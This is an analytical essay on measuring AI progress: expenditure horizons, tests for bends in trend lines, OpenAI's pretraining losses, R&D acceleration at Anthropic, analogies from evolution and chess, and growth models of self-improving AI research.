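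Extra spending helped with some kinds of task much more than others. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming problems, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 percentage points. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points on average, though the gain varied widely between models and the test had only 12 problems. Ord's concern about record results at impractical prices therefore seems to apply more to hard mathematics than to everyday software work.

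Neither Ord nor the reply counted the cost of the chip time that AI research needs for experiments. METR (2026) included it in a study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human labour, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind past records. It then had six models work alone for up to five days, starting from a record set in March 2026, at a cost of up to $10,000 each.

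METR summarised each result as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, so their horizon is zero. The best results were improvements of about 1% by GPT-5.5, with a horizon of $2,300, and about 1.5% by Claude Opus 4.8, with a horizon of $3,300. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for only about 50% to 60% of those gains. Much of the rest came from brittle tuning to the exact loss target.

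Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a comparison based on tokens would have left out most of the cost. METR doubts that a more economical setup would change the result much, because the agents ran out of good ideas. A person needs about $3,750 of labour to find a 1.5% gain, so even if Opus 4.8 had cost nothing to run, its expenditure horizon could not have exceeded that amount. The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If a 1% gain takes only $1,000 of labour, both horizons fall below $200, and if it takes $10,000, they rise to $9,400 and $14,400.

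An employer should also stop paying the agent well before the expenditure horizon. Suppose an agent finds a 0.8% gain for its first $500 and another 0.2% for the next $2,000, while a person charges $2,500 per 1%. The expenditure horizon is then $2,500, where the agent and the person cost the same. A person would charge $2,000 for the first 0.8%, so the employer saves $1,500 by stopping the agent at $500 and nothing by continuing to the horizon.

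These results are already dated. The study did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, according to the news site The Decoder. If an agent does better than people at every budget, the two curves never cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value. METR proposes measuring such an agent's returns in the same way as a person's, in dollars per 1% gain.

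## Testing for a sudden change in the curve

Most of the rates of progress given so far come from lines fitted to several years of data. If a trend has recently bent, extending the old line gives the wrong forecast. A sudden gain in capability or the start of self-sustaining acceleration should also appear in the data as a jump or a bend. But developers release only a few leading models a year, and the scores are noisy, so chance alone can produce a convincing bend.

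### Fitting a line with a bend

The simplest test compares a straight line with a line whose slope changes once:

y = p + q·t

y = p + q·t + s·max(0, t − t₀)

Here *t* is time, *t₀* is the date of the bend and *s* is the change in slope. The bent line always fits at least as well, because setting *s* to zero turns it back into the straight one. Analysts therefore charge it for its two extra parameters, often with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

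BIC = n × ln(RSS ÷ n) + k × ln(n)

RSS is the sum of the squared errors, *n* is the number of data points and *k* is the number of fitted parameters. The line with the lower BIC is the better choice. With 13 models, the penalty for the bend is 2 × ln 13, or 5.1, so the bent line has to cut the squared error by at least a third. With 100 models, a cut of 9% would be enough.

This penalty is too small if the analyst tries many dates for the bend and keeps the best one. A safer method is to simulate many data sets from the straight line with the same amount of noise, run the same search on each, and count how often chance produces an equally large improvement.

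A test for a bend also has to compare it with other shapes, such as a single jump or a smooth acceleration. To study whether AI progress had sped up, Epoch AI compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well it predicted the next six months, added the next data point and repeated the process. It then removed individual AI models from the data to see whether a different curve would have predicted best.

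Passing these tests on one data set is still weak evidence of a sudden change. The choice of scale can create false jumps, so the bend should also appear on a second reasonable scale. Checking data from other developers helps find the cause, because a change that affects the whole industry should show up at more than one company.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

The most debated bend of 2026 is in the pretraining losses that Pachocki published in November, which OpenAI measured on its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main levels as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. There is little basis for predicting which capabilities will appear at which loss, and Yudkowsky remarked,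 in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had done so.

Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted a bent line to these data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would take six months at the new pace and 3.6 years at the old one. The fit left out an unreleased internal model. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

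Part of the contrast may come from how the loss was measured. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart does not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 3% fewer fragments, the loss per fragment would rise by almost 0.03, enough to hide more than a year of progress at the old pace. That could make the early part of the curve look too flat, but it cannot explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

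Ord also suggested that newer models might predict code better simply because developers now train them on more of it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took the base models of 19 open-weight reasoning models and measured their losses on code, web text and a mixture of other material. The three measures were strongly correlated, and his main result hardly depended on which one he used. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, although OpenAI may have changed its training data more than the open-weight developers did.

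The data also mix models of very different sizes. GPT-4.5, a large model released in February 2025, had already reached 0.876, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scores about the same. GPT-5.2, released between them, scored close to GPT-4. OpenAI could therefore train a model with a much lower loss a year before the bend, but for a while it chose to release other models.

### Was the fall too fast, or the earlier stretch too flat?

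A scaling law can help show which part of OpenAI's curve is unusual. It converts a fall in loss into growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. The result depends on the floor of the loss, which nobody knows for OpenAI's code, so the table uses three possible values. The exponent of 0.15 comes from Hoffmann's scaling law. The last column assumes that the 0.76 model came about three and a half years after GPT-4.

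| Assumed floor | Growth per year before February 2026 | Growth per year after | Average per year from GPT-4 to the 0.76 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 times | 14 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 34 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.6 | 1.6 times | 230 times | 3.5 times |

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and efficiency at the frontier perhaps two- to fivefold, so effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 to 25 a year. By that standard, growth after the bend is ordinary with a floor of 0.4 but extraordinary with a floor of 0.6. Growth before the bend is far too slow with any of the three floors, and so is the average over the whole period. Reducing the exponent to 0.10, with a floor of 0.5, raises the average only to a factor of 3.7 a year.

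OpenAI's loss in late 2026 was therefore no lower than it would have been with steady scaling from GPT-4. This does not settle what caused the rapid fall, since Hoffmann's exponent comes from other text and OpenAI's runs may not have grown at the industry's pace. But an explanation has to account for the three years when loss fell slowly as well as the year when it fell quickly.

### Four explanations

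The fall could come from larger training runs, better data, a backlog of research that OpenAI released all at once, or AI systems that speed up research. Several of these causes could act together, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training runs grew faster | the bend disappears when loss is plotted against compute | the FLOP used for each model |
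| Training data improved | lower loss at the same compute, especially on text that resembles the new data | losses on several kinds of text, and old recipes retrained on the new data |
| Delayed research arrived together | a burst, then a return to an ordinary pace | when each improvement was ready, and the losses of the next few models |
| AI sped up research | the pace stays high or keeps rising as AI systems improve | monthly efficiency gains, and how much AI contributed to each |

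The first explanation would be the easiest to check. Raschka asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI has not published those figures. If the points on that plot fell on one smooth curve, OpenAI would only have moved faster along the same cost curve. If the newer models lay below it, the cost curve itself would have shifted.

Better data can clearly shift the curve. But the 12-fold efficiency gain that Patel and Han found over six years averages a factor of 1.5 a year, which is much too slow to produce the fall in 2026. For data to explain that fall, OpenAI's data would have had to improve suddenly, and there is no public evidence that it did.

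gw (2026) makes the case for delayed research in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Many people also believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. gw proposes that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used spare compute for a few larger runs in quick succession. GPT-6.2 followed Spud by five or six months, long enough for a large run of three to four months. gw does not claim that this explanation is definitely true, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

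This account fits the table above better than the others because it also explains the slow years. One or two more models could be enough to test it. With a floor of 0.5 and effective compute growing by a factor of 10 to 25 a year, OpenAI would need 9 to 13 months to go from a loss of 0.76 to 0.68, about twice as long as on METR's line. Reaching 0.68 within six months would count against this account, unless OpenAI had done an unusually large training run.

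The fourth explanation, help from AI, is an unlikely cause of the bend because of the dates. A model that appears in February or March 2026 depends on research from 2025, when AI systems were much less useful to researchers. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) draws on OpenAI's data about its research staff, whose use of AI tokens grew by about 900% after July 2026, months after the bend. By then, code per person had risen about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Experiments are an imperfect measure, since AI could help researchers choose better ones. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come "as soon as 2027", which suggests that he does not think it has happened yet. AI help may still explain some of the later progress in 2026.

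### Why the loss bent and the capability indices did not

Anthropic's losses, which Kaplan published on 4 December, provide a partial check at a second developer. METR then added a comparison to its analysis. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies measured loss on different data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The larger bend at OpenAI, where loss had been fairly flat, is roughly what gw's account predicts.

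Changing the scale has a greater effect than changing the developer. Neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows a break in early 2026. METR had expected one because loss should be related to at least some aspects of intelligence. On 5 December, its researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a short research note, a format METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length. Models that improve at this can score higher on benchmarks while their loss hardly changes, and both indices let models use many tokens.

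A hypothetical example shows how this could hide a bend. Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year before 2026, with 1 point coming from lower loss and 13 from better use of tokens. If the contribution from lower loss then grows to 7 points a year while the contribution from better use of tokens falls to 7, the index still rises by 14 points a year.

The example also shows that the explanation requires one source of progress to slow down just as the other speeds up, which is a weakness. This would be less of a coincidence if OpenAI had moved staff and compute from reinforcement learning back to pretraining. Ivanov's study of open-weight models confirms that the two sources are separate. At a fixed loss, the models' ECI scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the 13.3-point annual rise in the best open-weight score. Running old and new models with the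 same small limit on output tokens could test METR's idea. If it is right, scores under that limit should bend along with the loss.

A simpler possibility is that the indices bent too little for anyone to notice. If ECI's growth had risen by half in February 2026, from 14 to 21 points a year, the best score in December would be about 6 points above the old trend, which is less than the width of Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5. A sevenfold change in pace would be obvious within months, but the index cannot yet rule out a moderate one.

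### The change of pace in 2024

The evidence for an earlier bend is stronger, because it appears on several scales and researchers have two more years of data. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* describes a larger change, from a doubling every 7 months to one every 3.5. The estimated size of the change depends on which models the analyst includes and where the new trend starts.

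The best of Epoch's eight curves on the three measures that sped up was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data do not establish a precise growth rate. Developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer within the same few months, so the test cannot separate their effects.

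The best ECI scores show why it matters whether the fitted curve allows a jump. These scores come from an earlier release of Epoch's data, so they differ slightly from the current figures.

| Period | Best model at the start and end | Gain in ECI | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 to March 2023 | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| March 2023 to April 2024 | GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo | 1.5 | 1.4 |
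| April to December 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo to o1 | 15.0 | 22 |
| December 2024 to November 2025 | o1 to Gemini 3 Pro | 11.7 | 13 |

Progress was fastest in the months around the first reasoning models and then slowed, though it stayed well above the pace of 2022 and 2023. A bent line has no jump, so it can fit these points only by starting the steeper slope early. That may be why Epoch's date for the bend, April 2024, is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. The early scores are also very uncertain. For example, the interval for GPT-4 runs from 115 to 133.

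One of Epoch's four measures, an index based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no change, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real change. If Epoch's explanation is right, the speed-up of 2024 was partly confined to the kinds of work that developers trained for.

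The bend in the time horizon still appears after closer study of how METR measures it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, even though an error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR's longer tasks went to more skilled people, which would make the human times for those tasks too short and the trend wrong.

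In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. He found that difficulty barely increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of the easy range between early 2023 and late 2024. This strengthens the case for a bend in October 2024, because the easy range raised the pace before that date. A trend that starts at the beginning of 2024 includes part of the easy range and may exaggerate the speed-up.

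### One speed-up per company

Tracking only the industry's best score can also obscure differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist separated the ECI trend by developer and found that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled and its models became the best available, so for a time the industry's trend was the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic's pace did not change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company had therefore sped up once, rather than the whole industry doubling its pace twice.

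This matters because observers attribute OpenAI's speed-up to reinforcement learning for reasoning, but Anthropic's largely to AI systems that help with research. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up should not be the same event happening later.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by contrast, estimates that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that METR's investigators concluded that several causes may have started the speed-up but that AI is probably the main reason it continues. Anthropic redacted the investigators' reasons and most of the evidence they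 found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this conclusion.

The public part of the data can be read in more than one way. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's chart of Anthropic's scores in several ways. When the line included a jump at the first model of the larger Mythos family, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one instead of about twice. Starting the new trend ten weeks later gave 1.69. With the Mythos models left out, the rest rose by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 of the Mythos line. The two trends cannot both continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. METR had rejected a jump as the whole explanation, and dprkay's fits support that, because they still show an acceleration after the jump, though a smaller one.

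nostalgebraist's argument has a difficulty of its own, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its pace changed. The argument works only if Anthropic scaled up its reinforcement learning much later than that. Future data can help to decide. If reinforcement learning caused both speed-ups, each company's new trend should stay straight, and other developers should show a single change of their own. If AI help with research is the cause, Anthropic's line should keep getting steeper and OpenAI's should bend a second time.

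### How often technologies jump

Past technologies give a rough idea of how likely a sudden change is. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the research group AI Impacts looked for historical jumps in about forty technological trends and measured each jump by how many years of progress, at the previous rate, it brought at once. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress on at least one measure, and another 53 brought smaller or less certain jumps. Large jumps are therefore rare, and probably rarer than this count suggests, because the investigation looked partly at cases where people already suspected a jump.

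The recent changes in AI are small by this standard. The fall in OpenAI's loss from 0.88 to 0.76 equals about five and a half years of progress at the old pace, and the rise in the best ECI score between April and December 2024 equals between three and four years. But both trends were only a few years old, and each change was spread over several models, so they are closer to changes in slope than to the single events that AI Impacts counted.

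Nuclear weapons, the most famous jump in the survey, also show why ability and cost need separate tests. They increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts found no clear jump in the energy released per dollar, although the evidence on cost was weak.

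## Weighing evidence from human evolution and chess programs

Until a few years ago nobody could plot a cost curve for general AI, because no program could do more than a narrow range of tasks. People guessed its shape from cases where intelligence, or something like it, had already grown. The best known are the evolution of the human brain and the improvement of chess programs. Both are still useful, since evolution took brains from ape to human level and chess programs have been better than any human for almost thirty years.

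Judging such an analogy requires knowing the inputs, the results, and what else changed in the meantime. If a farmer doubles the fertiliser in a year of unusually good rain and the harvest doubles, we can't tell from the harvest alone how much of the increase came from the fertiliser.

### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky argued that human evolution shows no steep rise in the cost of added intelligence. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzees', and the two lines separated only about five million years ago. The brain's overall anatomy changed very little in that time, yet only humans developed science and went to the Moon. If each gain in ability had required ten times as much brain as the one before, our ancestors could not have made more than one such gain. If each had required ten times as much evolution, the later gains would have taken far longer than the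 earlier ones. Yudkowsky saw no such slowdown in the fossil record, where brain size increases linearly over time or slightly faster.

A mutation that gives its carriers a 3% advantage has only a 6% chance of spreading through the whole population, and spreading through a population of 500,000 takes about 875 generations. Engineers can plan several changes ahead and test them quickly, so Yudkowsky expected them to find each step easier than evolution did. An AI that did its own research would also do better work as it improved, so it would move up the same curve at an increasing speed.

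One objection is that selection probably concentrated on brains as our ancestors came to rely more on intelligence to compete, which could hide a rise in the amount of selection needed for each improvement. Yudkowsky accepted that selection had intensified but still thought steeply falling returns were unlikely. A mutation's chance of spreading is proportional to its benefit, so if later mutations had brought very small benefits, brain evolution would have nearly stopped.

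He also inferred from the growth of our ancestors' brains that improvements in how the brain worked must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allows the same thinking for 19%. If additional thinking were of little use, the species would keep the energy saving and its brain would shrink rather than grow.

This value is a benefit to fitness, meaning survival and reproduction, not a measure of intelligence per unit of brain. It depends on both how much intelligence the extra tissue adds and how many more descendants that intelligence brings. Doubling brain size could have made people only slightly cleverer and still increased their fitness, if slightly cleverer people won most contests for food and mates. Yudkowsky himself said that we can learn very little from the record about the size of the returns. His argument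 is evidence against the steepest cost curves, but we can't use it to estimate a slope for the others.

### Culture as the missing input

The economist Robin Hanson explained the human advantage differently in a debate with Yudkowsky that began on a blog in 2008 and continued in person in 2011. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) published it as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*; "foom" is Yudkowsky's word for very fast self-improvement. Hanson thought humans had overtaken chimpanzees mainly by accumulating knowledge. Language let them pass on discoveries precisely, and their free hands gave them more use for what they learned. A species gains little from culture until it can retain enough knowledge, and then the gains build on each other. A modest change in the brain could therefore have enormously increased what humans achieved without making individuals comparably more intelligent.

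Hanson expected the same of AI. He thought most of a mind's power comes from the many things it knows, and only a little from its basic design. He compared a mind to New York. A better-planned city in the desert would attract few people, because most of New York's value lies in the people already there and what they do. He therefore doubted Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a small project finds a better design and overtakes the rest of the world within weeks.

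Yudkowsky answered that culture helps only a brain that can absorb it. Kanzi, an ape who grew up among researchers, picked up a surprising amount of human communication but never learned to do science. Hanson replied that most animals cannot be domesticated, and that chimpanzees could do many simple jobs if they were willing to take orders. Unwillingness to take orders may explain why chimpanzees don't work as laboratory assistants, but it doesn't explain why a cooperative ape never learned algebra.

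Yudkowsky also argued that humans may have only just crossed the threshold for sharing knowledge. People pass on skills slowly, through speech and years of schooling, while an AI system could copy a complete skill to another system. He conceded that going from no sharing to a little might matter more than going from a little to perfect sharing.

Hanson's explanation makes human evolution weaker evidence about the cost of building intelligence. Population, language and the stock of knowledge all grew along with the brain, so we can't credit the whole gain in achievement to a fourfold increase in brain size. The explanation also suggests that AI can't repeat part of that gain, because language models have already been trained on much of the web.

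Events since the debate support each side on different points. No small project has left the others behind, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 were about equally capable, as Hanson's view would suggest. But in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also expected most of AI's value to come from many specialised tools, and thought human-level AI was at least a century away. Models built on the Transformer, a single general design, have since learned to write software, prove theorems and hold conversations, which makes both expectations look doubtful.

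### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

Even if going from ape to human took few resources, the resources needed for further gains could rise steeply. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) challenges the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, objecting mainly to the assumption that growth would keep accelerating over such a long stretch.

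The first problem is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, drug companies won approval for more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research. By the 2000s, they won fewer than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad thinks that using AIs as researchers would not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the questions being studied and not from whoever studies them.

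Bottlenecks could also slow progress. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad adds that past acceleration is weak evidence of future acceleration. In 1960, a well-known model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad makes a similar objection to the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that more intelligent systems would be at least proportionately better at designing their successors. Chalmers's example was the computer pioneer Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than an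 average person and produced something vastly better. This is a single case from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Yudkowsky's argument has a similar weakness, since the fossil record contains nothing more intelligent than humans.

Thorstad cites growth models by David Roodman (2020) and Tom Davidson (2021) that already account for ideas getting harder to find. Growth in these models can still accelerate because a growing economy pays for more research. Chips kept improving at a steady pace, even as ideas got harder to find, because the semiconductor industry increased its research effort about eighteenfold, or 7% a year. If AI increased research effort much faster than that, progress could speed up despite the growing difficulty.

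A bottleneck likewise limits acceleration without ruling out a large speed-up, because a process that becomes only ten times faster still does a decade of work in a year. Thorstad's arguments are strongest against growth across many orders of magnitude, and much weaker against a few years of very fast progress. He argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not given strong enough reasons to expect one, not that it is impossible.

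### What a doubling of computing speed buys in chess

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it, and chess is one of his main examples. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 points per doubling. The team behind IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had assumed 200 points per tenfold increase, or 60 per doubling. For the board game Go, Thompson and colleagues found 246 points per tenfold increase.

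They conclude that linear improvement requires exponentially more computing power. That is true of Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. But each tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 points, which multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by four, so a hundredfold increase multiplies them by sixteen. The returns still diminish when measured by the odds, but far less severely. Thorstad invites defenders of the hypothesis to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and both the odds of winning and METR's time horizon would qualify. But neither measures how much more research a more capable system can do, which is the question behind his challenge.

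In the data of Thompson and colleagues, computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings. But software improved over the same decades, so a calculation that includes only computing power attributes some of the gains from software to hardware. AI Impacts estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that hardware accounted for about half of the progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a survey by Katja Grace, who found that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware in chess, Go and several other fields. For chess, Grace took published estimates of the gain per hardware doubling and attributed the remaining progress to software, so any error in those estimates changes software's share.

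Running old software on newer hardware is a more direct test. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared Stockfish 3, a leading program from 2013, with Stockfish 13 from 2021. The old version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the new one, while good desktop processors had become about eight times faster. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three. Giving the old version eight times the computing power raised its rating by 189 points. That is half of the 379-point gap between the two versions in a public rating list, or 30% of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's own tests, where new versions play old ones. The experiment used only very fast games, so the split between software and hardware might differ at tournament speed.

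The split also depends on the computer used for the test. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* explains that programmers tune each engine for the machines of its day. Testing both programs on old hardware shows how much better the new one plays under the conditions the old one was tuned for, while testing them on new hardware also counts the new one's adaptation to faster machines.

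Doubling thinking time improves the strongest programs less than weaker ones. In *time odds matches*, two recent engines played against slower copies of themselves, with thinking times from one to sixteen seconds.

| Programs | Elo points per doubling of speed or time |
|---|---|
| All programs, 1957–2019 (Thompson and colleagues) | 73 |
| Stockfish 3, average over three doublings | 63 |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5, four successive doublings | 55, 47, 44, 34 |
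| Stockfish 14, four successive doublings | 37, 35, 15, 27 |

Games between copies of one engine tend to exaggerate differences, so the true gains for the last two engines may be even smaller. In a March 2026 forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass states that the best engines now gain almost nothing from a doubling. Frequent draws near perfect play probably explain much of this, and Blass expects larger gains in a version of chess without draws. The decline may therefore show only that chess has little room left for better play, which does not imply that research or engineering would reach a limit at the same level.

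### Passing the human level

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* dates superhuman chess to 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The relationship between computing power and rating did not visibly change at that point. A single straight line runs through Thompson and colleagues' data, from novice level to programs rated about 3,500, far above the human record of 2,882. On that line, a program rated 665 points above the record, as Stockfish 13 was, needs about 560 times as much computing power as one that equals the record. If improvement had suddenly begun to take much less computing power once programs passed the best humans, later programs would lie well above the line.

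A small bend could still have gone unnoticed, because the source of the ratings changed only nine years after Deep Blue's victory. Ratings up to 2006 come from games against people, and later ones come from games between programs. Software efficiency jumped more clearly in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Programs had been superhuman for 23 years by then, so the jump had nothing to do with reaching the human level.

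Playing chess at Kasparov's level does not take a fixed amount of computation. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov, by Yudkowsky's account, considered about two moves a second and was nearly as strong. Thompson and colleagues cite a later experiment indicating that modern software would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer.

Chess is therefore evidence against a general rule that intelligence becomes easy to increase beyond the human level. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's argument, which relied on abilities that chess programs lack. A program that beats the world champion still cannot read a library or persuade investors to buy it more hardware. It also does not take over the work of improving chess software, which people continued to direct. Researchers can use that work to estimate *r*. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024)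 does this by counting about 99 Elo points as one doubling of Stockfish's efficiency, but the result describes human research on a chess program, not a program that improves itself.

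## Working out when self-improvement pays for itself

People direct the work on Stockfish, so a stronger engine adds little to the effort that goes into the next version. If AI systems did AI research, each improvement would also increase the research effort. Self-improvement would then keep up its own pace if the extra effort at least made up for the next improvement being harder to find. Economists have a model of research that includes both effects, and most recent work on the question adapts it to AI.

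### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly steady in the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. For AI software, the central equation is

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of the software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of compute, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ accounts for researchers repeating each other's work or waiting for each other's results. Doubling the rate of progress takes twice as many researchers if λ is 1, and four times as many if λ is 0.5.

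The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ·L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1 and the staff stays the same, the growth rate halves every time A doubles, for example from 40% a year to 20% and then to 10%. A developer can keep the growth rate constant only by hiring, so that L^λ grows as fast as A^β. In that case λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, and therefore

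r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

If research input doubles every 14 months and efficiency doubles every 10 months, r is 1.4. Cumulative research input grows at the same rate as L in this case, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative input doubles. The definition applies whether humans or AI do the research, so economists can estimate r from human research.

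### Replacing the researchers with AI

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* then supposes that AI systems do all the research. The amount of research labour is now the compute that runs them multiplied by their efficiency:

L = C·A

A data centre that can run 1,000 AI researchers can run 2,000 of them after efficiency doubles. Putting C·A in place of L gives

growth rate of A = δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

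When A doubles, the additional researchers multiply the growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. With C held constant, growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. It slows down if r is below 1 and is exponential if r equals 1.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If every doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If every doubling takes only one and a half times as many (2, 3, 4.5), they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases,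 but progress speeds up in the second because the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

In general, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If λ is 1, then β is 1/r, and the factor is

2^(1/r − 1)

The table starts from a first doubling of 100 days.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First four doublings, in days | Ten doublings (1,024-fold) | All doublings together |
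|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 100, 135, 181, 244 | 5,350 days | no limit |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 1,000 days | no limit |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 100, 82, 67, 55 | 480 days | 557 days |
| 3.0 | 0.63 | 100, 63, 40, 25 | 268 days | 270 days |

The last column comes from the formula for a geometric series. If the first doubling takes *d* days and each later one takes *q* times as long as the one before, all the doublings take *d* ÷ (1 − *q*) days in total when *q* is below 1. When *q* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. At r = 1.4, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 557 days, so A becomes infinite on a fixed date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Hardly anyone expects one to happen, and those who use the model think it may describe a long stretch of progress before something else sets a limit.

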